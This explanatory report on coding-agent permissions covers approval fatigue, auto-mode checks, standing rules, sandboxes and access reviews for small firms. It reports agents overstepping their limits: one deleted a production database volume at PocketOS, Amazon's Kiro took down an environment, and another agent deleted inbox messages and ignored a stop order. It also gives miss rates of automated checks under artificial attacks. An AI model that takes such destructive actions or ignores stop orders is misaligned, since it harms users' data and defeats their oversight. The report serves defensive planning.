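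The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated check stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands one stopped and the other allowed, which is enough to reconstruct the full table of their decisions.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Check stopped it** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Check allowed it** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

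The table also shows that a person would add little to the check. If either could block a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the check alone. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check stopped but only 5% of those it missed. Because the two tended to miss the same commands, a person who reads requests in this way isn't an independent second layer of protection.

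Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check performed equally well throughout. Approval fatigue would produce this kind of decline. However, the article doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command. If the timing wasn't random, some of the decline could reflect differences between the testers who saw it early and those who saw it late. For example, someone who clicks through requests quickly may reach the fiftieth sooner.

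Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands. If that rate had held throughout, the overall approval rate would have been only three or four percentage points lower, so long sessions explain a small part of the failure. The rest could come from requests that are hard to understand, habits that form within the first few requests, or the setting of the experiment.

Testers were probably less careful because they were working in a test environment, on code that wasn't theirs, with nothing to lose. Akhawe and Felt describe the same problem in laboratory studies of browser warnings. In one study, more than 40% of participants said that being in a laboratory had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe or wanted to finish the task. In another, 53% of all participants clicked through a warning, compared with 36% of those logging in to their own bank accounts.

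That gap gives a rough idea of how much the setting might matter. If Anthropic's experiment inflated approvals in the same proportion, people doing their own work would approve about 59% of the dangerous commands and stop 41%. This is a guess based on one study with 57 participants, but even then people would stop far fewer of them than the check does.

Yan's experiment is another reason not to treat 13.6% as a fixed limit on human attention. Participants who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, although they had no more at stake than Anthropic's testers. They faced only 18 requests, written in plain language with the amount or recipient included. Seven of the 18 went too far, which frequently reminded participants that "no" could be the right answer. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered most. Together they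 suggest that people's performance depends heavily on what they are shown and how often.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the experiment to justify making the automated check the default in its product. It chose clearly dangerous commands, and a check built to find such commands may do better on them than on ambiguous ones. The article doesn't list the commands or describe how experienced the testers were. Because the comparison covers only dangerous commands, it can't show how often the check blocks harmless ones.

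None of this is likely to eliminate a gap of 75 percentage points. The experiment is good evidence that hurried approval catches few dangerous commands, but weaker evidence about careful reviewers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published five months earlier, acknowledges that the check is "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

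### What a 97% approval rate means

In the same article as the experiment, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% it reported in March. It takes this as a sign that many people click through by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show whether a developer is reviewing requests carefully. Suppose that of 1,000 requests, one is dangerous and 20 are merely unhelpful. A developer who judges every request correctly would approve 97.9% of them, and a developer who approves everything would approve 100%. The two rates are close because most requests deserve approval. To tell these developers apart, you would have to know how each responded to the 21 requests that should have been rejected.

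Claude Code can present a plan for a whole task and ask the user to approve it before starting. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Users who reject that many plans must be reading at least some of them, so their willingness to approve seems to depend on the kind of request.

But rejecting a plan doesn't usually prevent an accident. A user may reject one because it uses the wrong library or leaves out a feature, and doing so disrupts little because no work has started yet. Rejecting a single command halfway through a task interrupts work the user wants finished. The 39% is therefore evidence that people engage with plans, but not that they spot dangers in them.

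### Whether knowing the risks helps

Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than developers who didn't (70% against 43%). This result gives founders little support for relying on either a warning or an hour of security training alone to stop staff from approving requests unread.

One possible explanation is that heavy users hear about more incidents and approve more requests. After Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents, developers who knew of a problem still had 2.76 times the odds of frequently approving requests without close review. The plausible range was wide, from 1.32 to 5.78, and the adjustment couldn't account for every difference in developers' work. Careless approval may also have come first, making developers more likely to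 have an incident of their own.

The result therefore doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, or even that it has no benefit, since the developers in the 70% group might have been worse before they heard about an incident. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said reading horror stories about agents had made them more cautious. Training also differs from knowing about an incident because it can teach people what to look for. A fair test would randomly assign some teams to training and measure, months later, whether they caught more dangerous requests than the others.

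Still, developers who had this awareness were no more careful than others. This suggests that awareness isn't a strong protection, though something else may have outweighed its effect. Developers who were more concerned about risks were more likely to take some privacy precautions, such as removing sensitive details from prompts, but Wu and colleagues found no link between concern and the use of safeguards in any of 80 comparisons. Akhawe and Felt likewise found signs that technically skilled people ignored browser warnings more often than others did.

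Reminders also may not be enough. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands at the end of a session than at the beginning, though they knew just as much about them. If fatigue caused the decline, better-informed testers would still have to overcome it every day. An hour spent teaching a developer to create a limited database account is probably more useful than an hour spent teaching them to read requests carefully, because the account still restricts the agent when the developer is tired.

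### Requests that people can judge

The obvious improvement is to show what an action will change. For code, developers already have the diff, which shows the lines a change adds and removes. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. This may only mean that careful people are more likely to read diffs. But system administrators in the controlled experiments similarly made far fewer insecure fixes when the software gave them better information.

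Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that applies this idea to everything an agent does with files. It holds the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user reviews them together at the end and decides whether to keep them. YoloFS interrupts the user only for sensitive access, such as an attempt to read a private key, because nobody can undo a leak. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and needed less input from users. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the harmful changes were still waiting for the user's decision.

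These tests show that a person can get the chance to reject a bad change, but a tired person can skim a list of changed files too. YoloFS also can't hold back a command sent to an outside service, so it wouldn't have prevented the deletion at PocketOS. A small firm can get part of the benefit by having the agent work on a separate branch in Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code, and reading the changes before merging them. But Git doesn't track files outside the project or files the team has told it to ignore, which are often the sensitive ones.

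Adding information to an approval request doesn't always help, because people may not read it. Of Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 42.1% sometimes skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or the amount of it. The useful additions are probably short statements of which system the command affects, what it will change and whether anyone can reverse it. Previews may lead to better decisions, but Wu and colleagues list this as a hypothesis for future studies to test.

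It should also help if the agent asks less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that a sandbox cut approval requests by 84% in the company's internal use, because the agent could work freely inside fixed boundaries. In the five-person firm from the earlier examples, each developer runs four sessions a day and saves ten minutes on each. Suppose every session produces ten requests and reading one properly takes 20 seconds. Each developer would then spend about 13 minutes a day reading requests, a third of the time the agent saves. With 84% fewer requests, six or seven would remain each day, and the developer could spend a full minute on each in about half the total time.

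The developer may not use that minute, though. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, when they had seen few requests. In Yan's experiment, people who set their own rules received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18. Yet they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among people who answered every request. This comparison includes only actions for which those who set rules had chosen "ask", so it can't show that having fewer requests caused the difference. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

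Removing approval requests is most useful when something else, such as a sandbox, limits the damage an agent can do. An "ask" rule delays the decision until the moment when the user is most likely to be busy.

Reviewing plans is a good use of human judgment because it can reveal the kinds of problems that developers already look for. Wu and colleagues asked why developers stepped in while an agent was working. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or taken a wrong direction (65%), followed by changing more than they requested (51%). Only 34% had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Someone reading a plan can catch a misunderstanding in a minute, before it leads to dozens of commands.

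A plan can't cover problems the agent hasn't run into yet. At PocketOS, a plan for the staging task would presumably have looked harmless, because the agent decided to delete the volume only after it ran into a credential problem. Approval of a plan shouldn't extend to steps that weren't in it. The developers Wu and colleagues surveyed seem to want something similar, since 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

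A small firm could combine these measures by reviewing the agent's plan, letting it do routine work in a sandbox, and requiring individual approval only for the few actions that affect live systems or can't be undone. Those requests should look and work differently from routine ones. For example, a developer might have to type the name of the database before the agent can delete anything from it. The research on habituation supports making serious warnings distinct, although its experiments didn't involve agents. A developer could also get used to typing the name every day, so the firm would have to keep such requests rare.

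Even with better requests, a long run of approvals is poor evidence of what a person wants. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval can reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline, and that software shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference. A developer who has approved the same command forty times may have considered whether it was safe only once.

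## Letting an agent act without asking

A developer who is tired of approving the same command can give a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex a standing permission, which is a saved rule or mode that lets the agent take a class of actions without asking again. The developer makes this decision once, often in the middle of other work, but it can stay in force for months.

### From one approval to none

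According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a developer asked to approve a command can approve it once, approve similar commands too, or refuse. Sometimes the developer can also approve the command and switch the whole session to auto mode. None of these answers forbids anything permanently. To do that, the developer has to open the settings and write a rule.

In Claude Code, permission to edit files ends with the session, but choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command saves a rule that normally applies to every later session in the project. If the agent chained several commands together, one click can save up to five rules. Claude Code offers this option only when the request can show everything the new rule would cover, so a careful reader can see what they are granting.

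Developers can also write rules by hand, and these can be much broader. A team can share the rules by storing them with its code, so in a five-person firm, one developer's rule can let the other four people's agents act without asking.

Permission modes let an agent do more without asking than most rules do. One mode lets Claude Code edit files and run common commands such as `rm` and `mv` inside the project folder. Auto mode leaves most other decisions to a second model. Bypass mode turns off both approval requests and the automated check, although the team's "deny" rules still apply and Claude Code still stops by default at a few commands, such as one that would delete the home directory.

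Anthropic advises using bypass mode only in isolated environments where the agent can't cause damage. An agent in a disposable container with no live credentials may not need approval. On a laptop that holds the firm's passwords, the same mode exposes everything the developer's account can access.

A developer can also change modes while approving a plan. When Claude Code presents a finished plan, the first option usually both approves the plan and switches to auto mode. According to Anthropic, that option switches to bypass mode instead if the developer started the session with bypass mode available. Someone who has just checked that the plan uses the right library may choose that option without thinking much about the commands that will follow.

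### Why a Python rule permits almost anything

Suppose a developer saves two rules, `black *` and `python *`. The asterisk matches any text, so the rules cover every command that starts with `black` or `python`.

Black is a tool that tidies the layout of Python code. If the agent runs it at the wrong time, it might reformat files that nobody wanted to change, but the team can normally undo that from a saved version. Python runs programs, including ones the agent has just written, and those programs can delete folders, read saved passwords or send files to another computer. A rule that allows only the Python command therefore lets the agent do nearly everything the developer's account can do.

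| Saved rule | What the agent can run without asking |
|---|---|
| `black *` | A tool that changes the layout of code |
| `git log *` | Commands that show the project's history |
| `git *` | Every Git command, including those that discard work or publish code |
| `rm *` | Deletion of almost any file the developer can delete |
| `python *` | Any program the agent writes |

Some commands can do more than their names suggest. `find` searches for files, but it can also delete them and start other programs. The security company UpGuard (2026) found a rule allowing `find` in 29% of the Claude Code settings files it examined. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before using `find` to delete files or start programs, even if a saved rule allows `find` in general.

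In auto mode, Claude Code suspends the broadest permission rules. If a rule allowing all Python commands stayed active, the commands most able to cause damage would bypass the automated check. Claude Code keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a formatter. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of overly broad rules will always be incomplete. The suspended rules stay in the settings file and take effect again when the developer leaves auto mode.

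### How common standing permissions are

According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code in June 2026 had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Five percent allowed every command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python. If both figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, 97% of those with a rule had a very broad one.

Sixty-two percent of users had also reduced approval requests by using bypass mode or clicking "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

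The share of users with a handwritten rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. That pace can't last, because the share would reach 100% in less than a year. Some growth would occur even without a change in habits, since a person who writes one rule and leaves it in place continues to count. But new users have had less time to write rules and would tend to lower the share, so an increase while the number of users was growing rapidly would be harder to explain this way.

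These figures measure how often people give agents standing permission, but not how often that permission is excessive. Some bypass sessions may run in containers, and a Python rule does little harm on a machine with nothing valuable on it. The figures also come from Anthropic's case for making auto mode the default. Still, a practice found in a quarter of all interactive sessions is hard to call rare.

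### Whether people change or the mix of users does

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. Anthropic interprets the gradual increase as steadily growing trust.

The increase in automatic approval could also occur if no users changed their habits. The study covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it on February 18, 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time must have averaged about five a day, including weekends. These heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

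For example, suppose 10% of new users are heavy users who use automatic approval in 42% of their sessions, everyone else uses it in 18%, and neither rate changes over time. The average among new users is about 20%. If only the heavy users remain by 750 sessions, the average is 42%. This would produce Anthropic's curve even if no one became more trusting.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first session to their 750th. They would also have to account for Claude Code's default setting, which required manual approval at the time. Some users may have wanted to skip approval from the first day and only later learned how.

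There is some evidence that giving an agent more freedom can be a reasonable response to better results. Among Anthropic's own employees, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But a firm also needs to know how likely an agent is to do damage, and an agent can become much better at fixing bugs without becoming less likely to delete the wrong database.

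I would expect both individual change and a changing mix of users to contribute.

 Either way, a firm whose developers use agents heavily should assume that many of their sessions run without anyone approving individual actions.

### Whether interruption can replace approval

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. (A turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it stops.) Anthropic argues that experienced users have changed how they supervise the agent, letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

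The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data less favorably, emphasizing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both interpretations fit the data, because the intervention rate nearly doubled but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interruption.

The reasons for interrupting matter more than the rate. Users interrupted to supply missing technical information or correct the agent in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Preventing damage isn't among the five most common reasons Anthropic lists, although some corrections may have prevented it. The study doesn't show whether people interrupted most in the sessions that ran on automatic approval.

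Interrupting an agent works well when it spends twenty minutes rewriting code the wrong way. It's much less useful against a single destructive command, because the person usually sees the command only once it is running, and it can finish within seconds, as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS did.

Somebody also has to watch the agent while it works. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, quotes an engineer at the autonomous-driving company Nuro who left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three proposed code changes to review in the morning. Reviewing finished work is a sensible way to supervise code, but it can't stop an agent from deleting something overnight.

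A firm could monitor most of an agent's work and require approval only for actions that nobody can undo. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls through Anthropic's public API, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a person at a firm whose agent made 200 calls a day would have to approve one or two a day. The actual number could be quite different, because a model classified the calls and they came from many kinds of agents.

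### What public settings files show

Claude Code saves "don't ask again" rules in local settings files, and UpGuard collected 18,470 of these files from public projects on GitHub. Of these, 22.2% allowed any `rm` command, 19.7% allowed the agent to push code to a shared repository, and 14.5% allowed any Python program.

UpGuard's press release, *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026), overstates the data. UpGuard counted files, and one developer can have several. Permission to delete files is also narrower than unrestricted access to a workstation. Only 2.6% of the files allowed the agent to start a shell, which can run any command, although the Python rules allow nearly as much.

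The study also probably leaves out many developers who never saved a permission, since they may have no such file. Most people keep these files off GitHub, and those who publish them may be less careful than others or have less to protect. UpGuard sells a product that looks for overly broad permissions, and promotes it in the same press release.

Even so, one in five isn't necessarily too high. Anthropic found that 43% of users had interpreter rules, about three times the share of UpGuard's files that allowed Python. The two figures can both be right because Anthropic counted users rather than files, so a developer with a broad rule in just one of ten projects would still be included. Anthropic's data is also several months newer.

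In a second study of public projects, *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) found explicit permission limits in only 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files, or 0.5%. This need not contradict UpGuard's figure, because Madatha counted files that stated what an agent was allowed to use, while UpGuard counted files that allowed particular risky commands. A file without a stated limit doesn't necessarily grant broad access. The sample also included instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, which can't enforce permissions.

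Madatha calls the 0.5% figure indicative, because the software that searched for permissions was unreliable and found so few of them. The study also supports Madatha's proposal for a tool to manage these files. UpGuard's closest equivalent is 1.1%, the share of settings files with any "deny" rule. Both results suggest that developers rarely write down what an agent must not do. This may be partly because Claude Code's approval requests offer to save a permission but not a prohibition.

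Neither study can show how the permissions accumulated. A file with forty rules could come from forty separate clicks or one copied template. Copying is common. About 10% of the configuration files Madatha tracked, which included files for other automated tools, were exact duplicates of files in other projects.

### When the vendor changes the default

An agent's access can also change without anyone on the team doing anything. Auto mode began as an optional preview for Team customers, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its individual and Team plans would use it by default from August 14. It remained optional for Enterprise customers to give their administrators time to review the change.

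Enterprise customers later got the same default. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which its publisher checked against the software on November 12, lists a few exceptions, including automated scripts and organizations that use a special configuration for US health-privacy law.

Small organizations on the cheaper plans therefore had a week's notice, although they are the least likely to employ someone to review such changes. A Team administrator could prevent the change by setting a different default. Otherwise, a developer who had never chosen a mode saw a notice in the first affected session. The team's settings file stayed the same, so anyone who later checked only that file would not see that the agent now needed fewer approvals.

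The new default gave the agent more freedom with developers who had been reading every request, and probably less with developers who had allowed all Python commands, because the check now reviewed those commands. People who had chosen bypass mode as their default kept it unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch, so the change did least for some of the users who had the fewest protections.

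Two firms that install different agents and keep the default settings can end up giving them very different levels of access. Of the eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues studied, Codex has the most extensive safety controls, combining fixed rules, a model that reviews actions and a sandbox enforced by the operating system. OpenCode and Pi are permissive, and at the other extreme from Codex, Mini-SWE-Agent, a small program for research, limits only its spending and number of steps.

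Vendors can also use defaults to protect people. Claude Code ignores a project's settings if they would start a session in auto or bypass mode, so a developer who downloads a stranger's project can't accidentally get either mode from it.

### Sandboxes and fixed prohibitions

A sandbox works well against the problem of broad rules because it doesn't depend on how a command is worded. If the agent can reach only one folder, a Python program it writes can delete only what is in that folder. The firm can then let the agent run Python freely without exposing the rest of the computer.

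Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuration and some tasks need access to the network or other parts of the computer. An agent that installs software packages, for instance, usually needs to download them. Each exception a developer adds gives the agent more access, so a sandbox can grow more permissive over time, as a list of saved rules can.

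A sandbox on a laptop also can't control what a credential does on an outside service. At PocketOS, a sandbox would have helped if it had hidden the file containing the token or blocked connections to Railway. But if the agent had needed both the token and the connection for its work, the sandbox wouldn't have stopped the deletion.

Fixed prohibitions still apply when people approve actions carelessly. Claude Code applies a "deny" rule in every mode, so a rule that a developer sets when they have time to think will still apply six months later, when a tired colleague clicks "don't ask again".

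Deny rules work best on actions that have their own name. If a connected service has a separate tool for deleting records, the team can deny that tool, which hides it from the model. Shell commands are harder to block because the rule matches only their text. A broad rule can also block harmless commands. For example, a rule that denies every command for Amazon's cloud service also blocks those that only list files, and an "allow" rule can't make an exception for them.

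The companies Vorwerck interviewed used auto mode but also prohibited some actions. Engineers at Nuro blocked recursive deletion, which removes a folder and everything in it. An engineering manager at Garner Health, which has 550 employees, stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto, a payroll software company, turned off auto mode when working on production systems and checked each action by hand. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they are poor evidence of how often the approach fails, but a five-person firm could copy their rules in a few minutes.

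Telling the agent about a limit in conversation is less dependable. Auto mode treats a remark such as "don't push" as a reason to block matching actions, but the limit can disappear when the harness condenses a long conversation. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

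### Rules that people write in advance

A prohibition can protect people only if they are willing to write it. In Yan's experiment, the 35 participants who set rules in advance wrote four each, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow", so participants postponed about four out of five decisions they could have made in advance.

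| | Approved every action | Automated check first | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions. After statistical adjustment, their share was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who approved every action (plausible range 8 to 32 points). It was also lower than that of the group with the automated check, but this difference was smaller and no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

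The "allow" rules accounted for few of the unrequested actions. Of the 148 that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked, and 15 ran automatically.

Participants allowed 36 of the assistant's 70 attempts involving private information, through either their rules or their approvals. If everyone had chosen "never" for this category, the group would have blocked about 54% of all unrequested actions instead of 39.6%.

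But participants couldn't have known in advance that "never" would block no useful actions in that category. In the other three, "never" would also have blocked useful actions, such as paying for the airport ride the user had requested. With only four broad categories, "ask" was often a reasonable choice. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient while still asking about new ones.

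In the group with the automated check, the check correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to a person, but participants approved 46% of them. A check that finds every problem can still fail if it leaves the decision to someone who tends to say yes. Claude Code's auto mode normally blocks the action instead and lets the agent look for another approach, so a person has to make a deliberate effort to overrule the block.

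The experiment lasted only about 11 minutes, and assignment wasn't fully random because Yan put some later recruits straight into the group that wrote rules. The results are also better evidence of how people outside software use broad rules than of how developers would write rules for their own systems.

### Automated checks

The automated check in Claude Code caught far more dangerous commands than the 1,053 testers did. In May and June 2026, Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained unrequested harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

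These percentages describe only the flagged sessions. If Anthropic's systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, serious harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, which reverses the result. Anthropic doesn't report what share of each kind of session it flagged.

Users also chose their own mode at the time. Anthropic recommended careful human review for high-stakes systems, so people may have used manual approval more often for work that could damage production. The data is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it can't show how much of the difference the check caused.

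In Anthropic's earlier tests, which measured the check's mistakes more directly, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's employees. If a five-person firm's agents made 200 similar calls a day, it would wrongly block about one a day. A wrong block usually does little harm, because the agent can try something else.

The check also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Users can reduce this problem by naming exactly what they want the agent to change. Independent tests have also found many misses. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) suggests that clearer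 limits on the task make such checks more accurate.

Anthropic has since improved the check, after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks and suggested changes. The miss rate on those attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that these figures aren't estimates for ordinary use. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers.

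Another of Anthropic's results provides little evidence of how well the check works, because the company's latest models resisted almost every attack without it. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic paid for, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against these models in auto mode, but the average success rate in bypass mode was only 0.09%.

A small firm also has to consider how much more work an agent does once it stops asking. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. If the agent therefore attempts more actions, even a check that misses few harmful ones can let more of them through in total. At a miss rate of 17%, an agent that attempted six seriously harmful actions in a year would complete about one.

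That is far better than completing all six, but one may be enough to lose a customer database. Claude Code's check should block actions like the PocketOS deletion by default, because the agent destroyed stored data that it hadn't created and that nobody had asked it to delete. With such a check, the firm would probably have kept its database.

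## Reviewing an agent's access and taking it back

An automated check can block a harmful command, but it doesn't remove the access that made the command possible. In a small firm, the token, the connected mailbox and the saved rule will probably stay until somebody sets aside time to remove them, whether or not anyone still needs them.

### Why access outlives its purpose

Suppose a developer gives an agent a token to move customer records to a new database. The move takes a week, but the token still works a year later.

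One reason people keep an agent's old token is that deleting it might break something. The agent may have started using the same token for a nightly report, and the easiest way to find out is to delete the token and wait. *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023), a study of app permissions, found that some phone users had the same worry and wouldn't remove a permission from a working app in case the app crashed. Many others (57.9%) didn't know how to remove one.

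The token may also have no owner. If the developer has left or forgotten about it, a colleague who finds it won't know what it is for and will probably leave it alone. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, only 15% of organizations said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

Keeping the token has no visible downside. Deleting it could bring an angry message the next morning, while the accident that deletion would prevent may never happen. Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, describes the result in Zorz (2026), *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, saying that companies plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes."

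### How often old authority appears in reported incidents

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure, and an incident can belong to more than one. It assigns 44 incidents (6.3%) to "overextension of delegated authority", in which permissions or decisions that users delegated for one purpose gradually extend to broader activities.

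In 28 of the 44 incidents, the agent was working with high autonomy, meaning it made decisions and acted on them by itself between points of human involvement. Those 28 are 12% of all high-autonomy incidents, while the other 16 are 4% of the remaining incidents. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from such differences, because the databases contain only reported incidents and most high-autonomy incidents are recent.

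The category covers more than forgotten permissions. Microsoft's Copilot kept returning content from more than 20,000 GitHub repositories after their owners had tried to cut off access by making them private or deleting them. Saved copies were still available. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned to fix a bug in December 2025. It deleted and recreated a whole environment, which took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. This looks less like drift than like an agent having too much access from the start of a task.

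The 44 incidents can't show how many accidents involved access that someone should have revoked. Some involved no such access, and news reports of others may not have mentioned how old the agent's access was. Wang and colleagues' search also seems to have missed about 230 incidents. They checked 280 of the 2,775 records they had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study.

A larger category, with 261 incidents, covers agents that went beyond what the user had asked for in the current task. The high-autonomy incidents included 91 of these and 28 of overextended authority. Removing old access is worthwhile, but based on these incidents it probably matters less than limiting what an agent can do during its current task.

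### What companies review

Many large organizations deploy AI tools without first reviewing permissions thoroughly. Syskit, which sells tools for managing Microsoft 365, commissioned a survey of 327 IT and security decision-makers at British and American organizations with at least 500 employees. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 43% had completed a thorough permission review before deploying AI tools such as Copilot, while the rest had done a partial review or none. Only 22% had a formal policy on what agents could access, and 9% let an agent inherit all the permissions of the person who deployed it.

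The 43% figure covers AI tools in general, including some that only find and summarize documents. It also includes reviews done before deployment, so it doesn't show how many companies checked again later.

In an October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, reported by Zorz, 70% said they let AI take actions that would have required a person's approval a year earlier. This could be drift or a reasonable response to better models. Only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took, which is more worrying because a company without such a record may not know which permissions its agents still use. The executive who comments on the results works for Illumio, which sells software for containing attacks and benefits from concern about them.

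Respondents were much more confident than these practices seem to justify. In the survey Zorz reports, 84% said they could see how AI reached their data and systems. Cequence, which sells security for AI agents, sponsored a survey in which 94% were confident that their agents had no excess access, but only 33% limited agents to the access they needed. TechInformed reports that the survey covered 202 decision-makers at organizations with at least 1,000 employees.

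In Syskit's survey, 83% said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data, but only 4% could give an auditor a complete report within an hour. Part of this gap may come from the difference between the questions, since a company could have a good idea of who has access and still need a day to document it.

These percentages don't apply to small firms. Two of the surveys excluded them, and the third questioned people in a job that a firm of five would rarely have. The large companies' difficulties are still informative, because half of the organizations in Syskit's *State of M365 governance report 2026* (2026) manage permissions with only one or two people. A small firm may also have one person for the job, but with far fewer permissions to check. If someone decides to do the review, it could plausibly take an hour or two, compared with days at a large company.

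A survey of managed service providers, which run other companies' IT, may better reflect small firms' experience. PPC Land's *Augmentt 47% of MSPs faced AI or Copilot data exposure* reports that 47% of 193 people at such providers knew of an AI-related data exposure or near miss at a client in the past year. The share of clients affected could be much lower. If each provider had 40 clients, a rate of about 1.6% per client would produce the 47%. Augmentt sells security tools to these providers.

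### A review that one person can do

The reviewer starts with a list of grants, which are the accounts, tokens, connected services and saved rules that add to what an agent can do. The list should give each grant's scope, owner, purpose, date of last use and end date.

Saved rules are in the agent's settings files on each developer's machine. Tokens and connected apps usually appear in the account settings of the service that issued them, often with the date of last use. The reviewer should check both places.

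Scope and purpose need separate columns in a record of an agent's access. At PocketOS, the purpose of the Railway token would have been "web domains", which would not have shown everything the token allowed. A reviewer who looked up its scope might have discovered the problem.

The date of last use can mislead if an agent shares a person's account, since it may reflect the person's work. This is probably common. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human actions* reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals at organizations of various sizes. Aembit, which sells access controls for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

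For each grant, the reviewer asks the owner which current task needs it. If no task does, the reviewer revokes the grant. If the task needs less access than the grant gives, the reviewer narrows it. Otherwise, the reviewer renews it with a new end date. Nobody can renew a grant until it has an owner.

Suppose a five-person firm has 24 access grants to review. If deciding whether to keep each one takes three minutes, the review takes 72 minutes. Nine of the grants have gone unused for 60 days.

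| | Remove | Narrow | Renew | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused for 60 days | 6 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Used in the past 60 days | 1 | 3 | 11 | 15 |
| **Total** | **7** | **4** | **13** | **24** |

Six of the unused grants belong to finished work, including the token for moving customer records. The seventh is a login that can change a database its task only needs to read. The other two are a connection to the accounting service for the quarterly tax return and a login for restoring backups. The firm still needs both, so deleting every grant unused for 60 days would have been a mistake.

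Grants in regular use can be more dangerous than unused ones. Every day the agent relies on a rule that lets it run any Python program, so a search for unused access would never find that rule. The reviewer replaces it with rules for the three scripts the agent needs and makes sure the agent can't edit those scripts. The reviewer also removes a token that the agent had been using without anyone's knowledge.

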